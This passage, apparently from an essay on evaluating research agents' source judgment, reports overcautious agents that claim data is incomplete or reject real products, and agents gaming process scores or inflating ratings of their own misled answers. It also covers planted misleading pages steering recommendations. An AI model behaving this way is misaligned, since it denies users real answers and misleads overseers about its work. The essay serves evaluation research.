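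Language models are cheaper graders, but an agent shouldn't grade itself. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own product recommendations from 0 to 1, and had GPT-5.4 mini rate the same answers without knowing whether misleading pages had influenced them. For the 189 answers that recommended the planted product, the models' own ratings averaged 0.609 and the outside ratings 0.297, a gap of 0.312. For the 669 answers that didn't, the gap was only 0.049. Some of this difference may arise because the most easily misled models supplied most of the 189 answers, and those models may rate answers higher in general. Even so, self-grading seems least useful when the agent has been misled.

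An outside model can also be unreliable if the question is too broad. Bosse and colleagues found that a model asked to list any problems in a trace raised many false alarms and missed most of the real problems. Asking about one kind of mistake at one step worked much better, but checking a trace this way cost more than running the agent. Their list of mistakes included gullibility, or taking a poor source at face value, but they didn't publish results for it because they trusted the automatic grades for only three other mistakes. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should compare their grades with those of several people before relying on them. Three runs of one model are likely to share errors, so they shouldn't be treated as three separate raters.

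### Gaming and too much doubt

Once developers know how a test works, they can train agents to score well without improving the agents' judgment. The raters in the intelligence study complained that the standards rewarded reports for headings and neatly separated information, whatever the quality of the reasoning. A research agent could similarly attach a reliability grade to every source without using the grades.

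Some of the six scores are easy to inflate. An agent can raise its look-up rate by searching for the owner of every site, and its coverage by opening every page. Adding domains would inflate a domain count, but not a count of origins. Bosse and colleagues limit how many items an agent can return in some tasks, so that it can't score well by listing everything. An evaluator could similarly limit pages and searches, and credit a look-up only if the source was unfamiliar and the agent's answer reflected what it found.

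A penalty for waste needs careful design because it could also penalize sensible checks. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the MiroMind Team, lowers a system's efficiency score for repeated queries and for information it retrieves but never uses. If an agent looks up a trade site, finds nothing wrong and continues as before, the look-up may seem useless, but a careful researcher would have made the same check.

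Paired tests are harder to game because an agent can't do well by ignoring all new evidence. An agent that always answers 50% gets a perfect score of 0 when the evaluator adds copies or reveals their origin, but 0 is a poor score when an independent report should have raised its confidence. The evaluator therefore has to report all three scores together, and also has to use new pages each time.

Agents can also be too skeptical. Shah and Ozgur describe an o1 run that made ten searches and page openings, then reported that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rejections of a real product in SearchGEO, described earlier, are another example. A test needs enough true claims and real products for these errors to lower the score.

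How much doubt is right depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose accepting a false claim costs F and rejecting a true one costs M. Accepting has the lower expected cost when the probability that the claim is true exceeds

F / (F + M)

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold for accepting a claim is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, so two independent reports that bring a claim's probability to 80% aren't enough. An agent can often avoid this choice by reporting the claim with its probability and letting the user decide.

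### Weights for news, science and law

A single total would require weights for the six scores, and the right weights differ between fields. In breaking news, the first reports often come from one agency or one witness, so counting origins matters a lot. An agent may also have to answer before a second origin exists, and it should get credit for saying that there is only one. In science, two papers by different authors may use the same patients, so the agent has to check the data as well as the publisher. A question about what a statute says usually has one decisive source, the current text. Independent summaries would add little to it, so an agent that kept looking for confirmation would be wasting time.

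The choice of weights can decide which agent wins. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 for counting origins and 0.5 for tracing claims to their origin, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.9. Agent A wins by 0.70 to 0.65 if the two scores have equal weight, but agent B wins by 0.73 to 0.63 if tracing has twice the weight of counting.

| Weights (counting, tracing) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| News: 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
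| Law: 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

*MiroEval* handles differences between tasks by having a language model choose the criteria and weights when it scores each report. This is flexible, but it adds another judgment that could be wrong and makes scores harder to compare across tasks. For source judgment, it seems better to publish the six scores separately. An evaluator who needs a total could fix the weights for each field before seeing any results.

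### The case for scoring only the answer

This is a lot of work, and there is a good argument for skipping most of it. Users want correct answers with the right amount of confidence. If an agent provides them, it hardly matters whether it looked up publishers as a fact-checker would. An agent may find a better method, which a process score would penalize. More searching isn't always better either. In one of Shah and Ozgur's runs, GPT-5 searched or opened pages 162 times to build a timeline and still got the order wrong.

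Process measures can also be poor predictors of task scores. Bosse and colleagues used three measures: how often an agent invented information, repeated itself or forgot what it had read. Together, these explained only about 13% of the variation in task scores on new data.

Forecasting questions can be scored on the answers alone, without a grader deciding whether each source was good. FutureSearch gave agents a frozen collection of web pages and 2,015 yes-or-no questions about events that were still in the future when the pages were stored. Once the outcomes were known, it calculated the average squared error of the forecasts. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116 and GPT-6 Astra 0.137, whereas always answering 50% would give 0.25.

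Claude Opus 5's training data ran to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, so it might have included some outcomes. The scores alone could not rule this out, so FutureSearch also examined the model's traces for its largest wins and found that every important source it had cited was published before the date of the question. This check and several others found no sign of leaked outcomes.

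Accuracy also depends on which questions the evaluator asks. If the most copied figure is right for 90% of the questions, an agent that always repeats it scores 90% without judging any source. The evaluator can remove this advantage by making the most copied figure wrong half the time, which is easy in an invented world and difficult with real pages. Many research questions also have no known answer, so Bosse and colleagues had to compare some estimates with an analyst's opinion.

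Developers learn little about what to fix from a score for the answer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, warn of an "illusion of competence" when an evaluation ignores a flawed process behind a correct answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) similarly criticizes tests of the final result for not locating the step at which the research first became unreliable. In *MiroEval*, for example, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-Plus had the second-highest score of 13 systems for critical thinking during its research, which includes judging how reliable sources are, but the second-lowest for whether its report's conclusions could be traced back to that research. A developer who saw only its weak reports might try to improve the searching, when the writing seems to need more work.

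On that benchmark's text-only tasks, systems that score higher on process also tend to score higher on their finished reports, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the published scores. The correlation probably overstates the connection, because part of the process score measures how well the report matches the research, and models from one company graded both. MiroMind's own systems also took three of the top four places.

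When the answers are known, a test should probably give the most weight to accuracy and calibration on questions where following the majority doesn't lead to the right answer. Process scores can then help explain why an agent failed. They can also substitute for accuracy when there is no answer key, but only if they have predicted accuracy on questions that had one.
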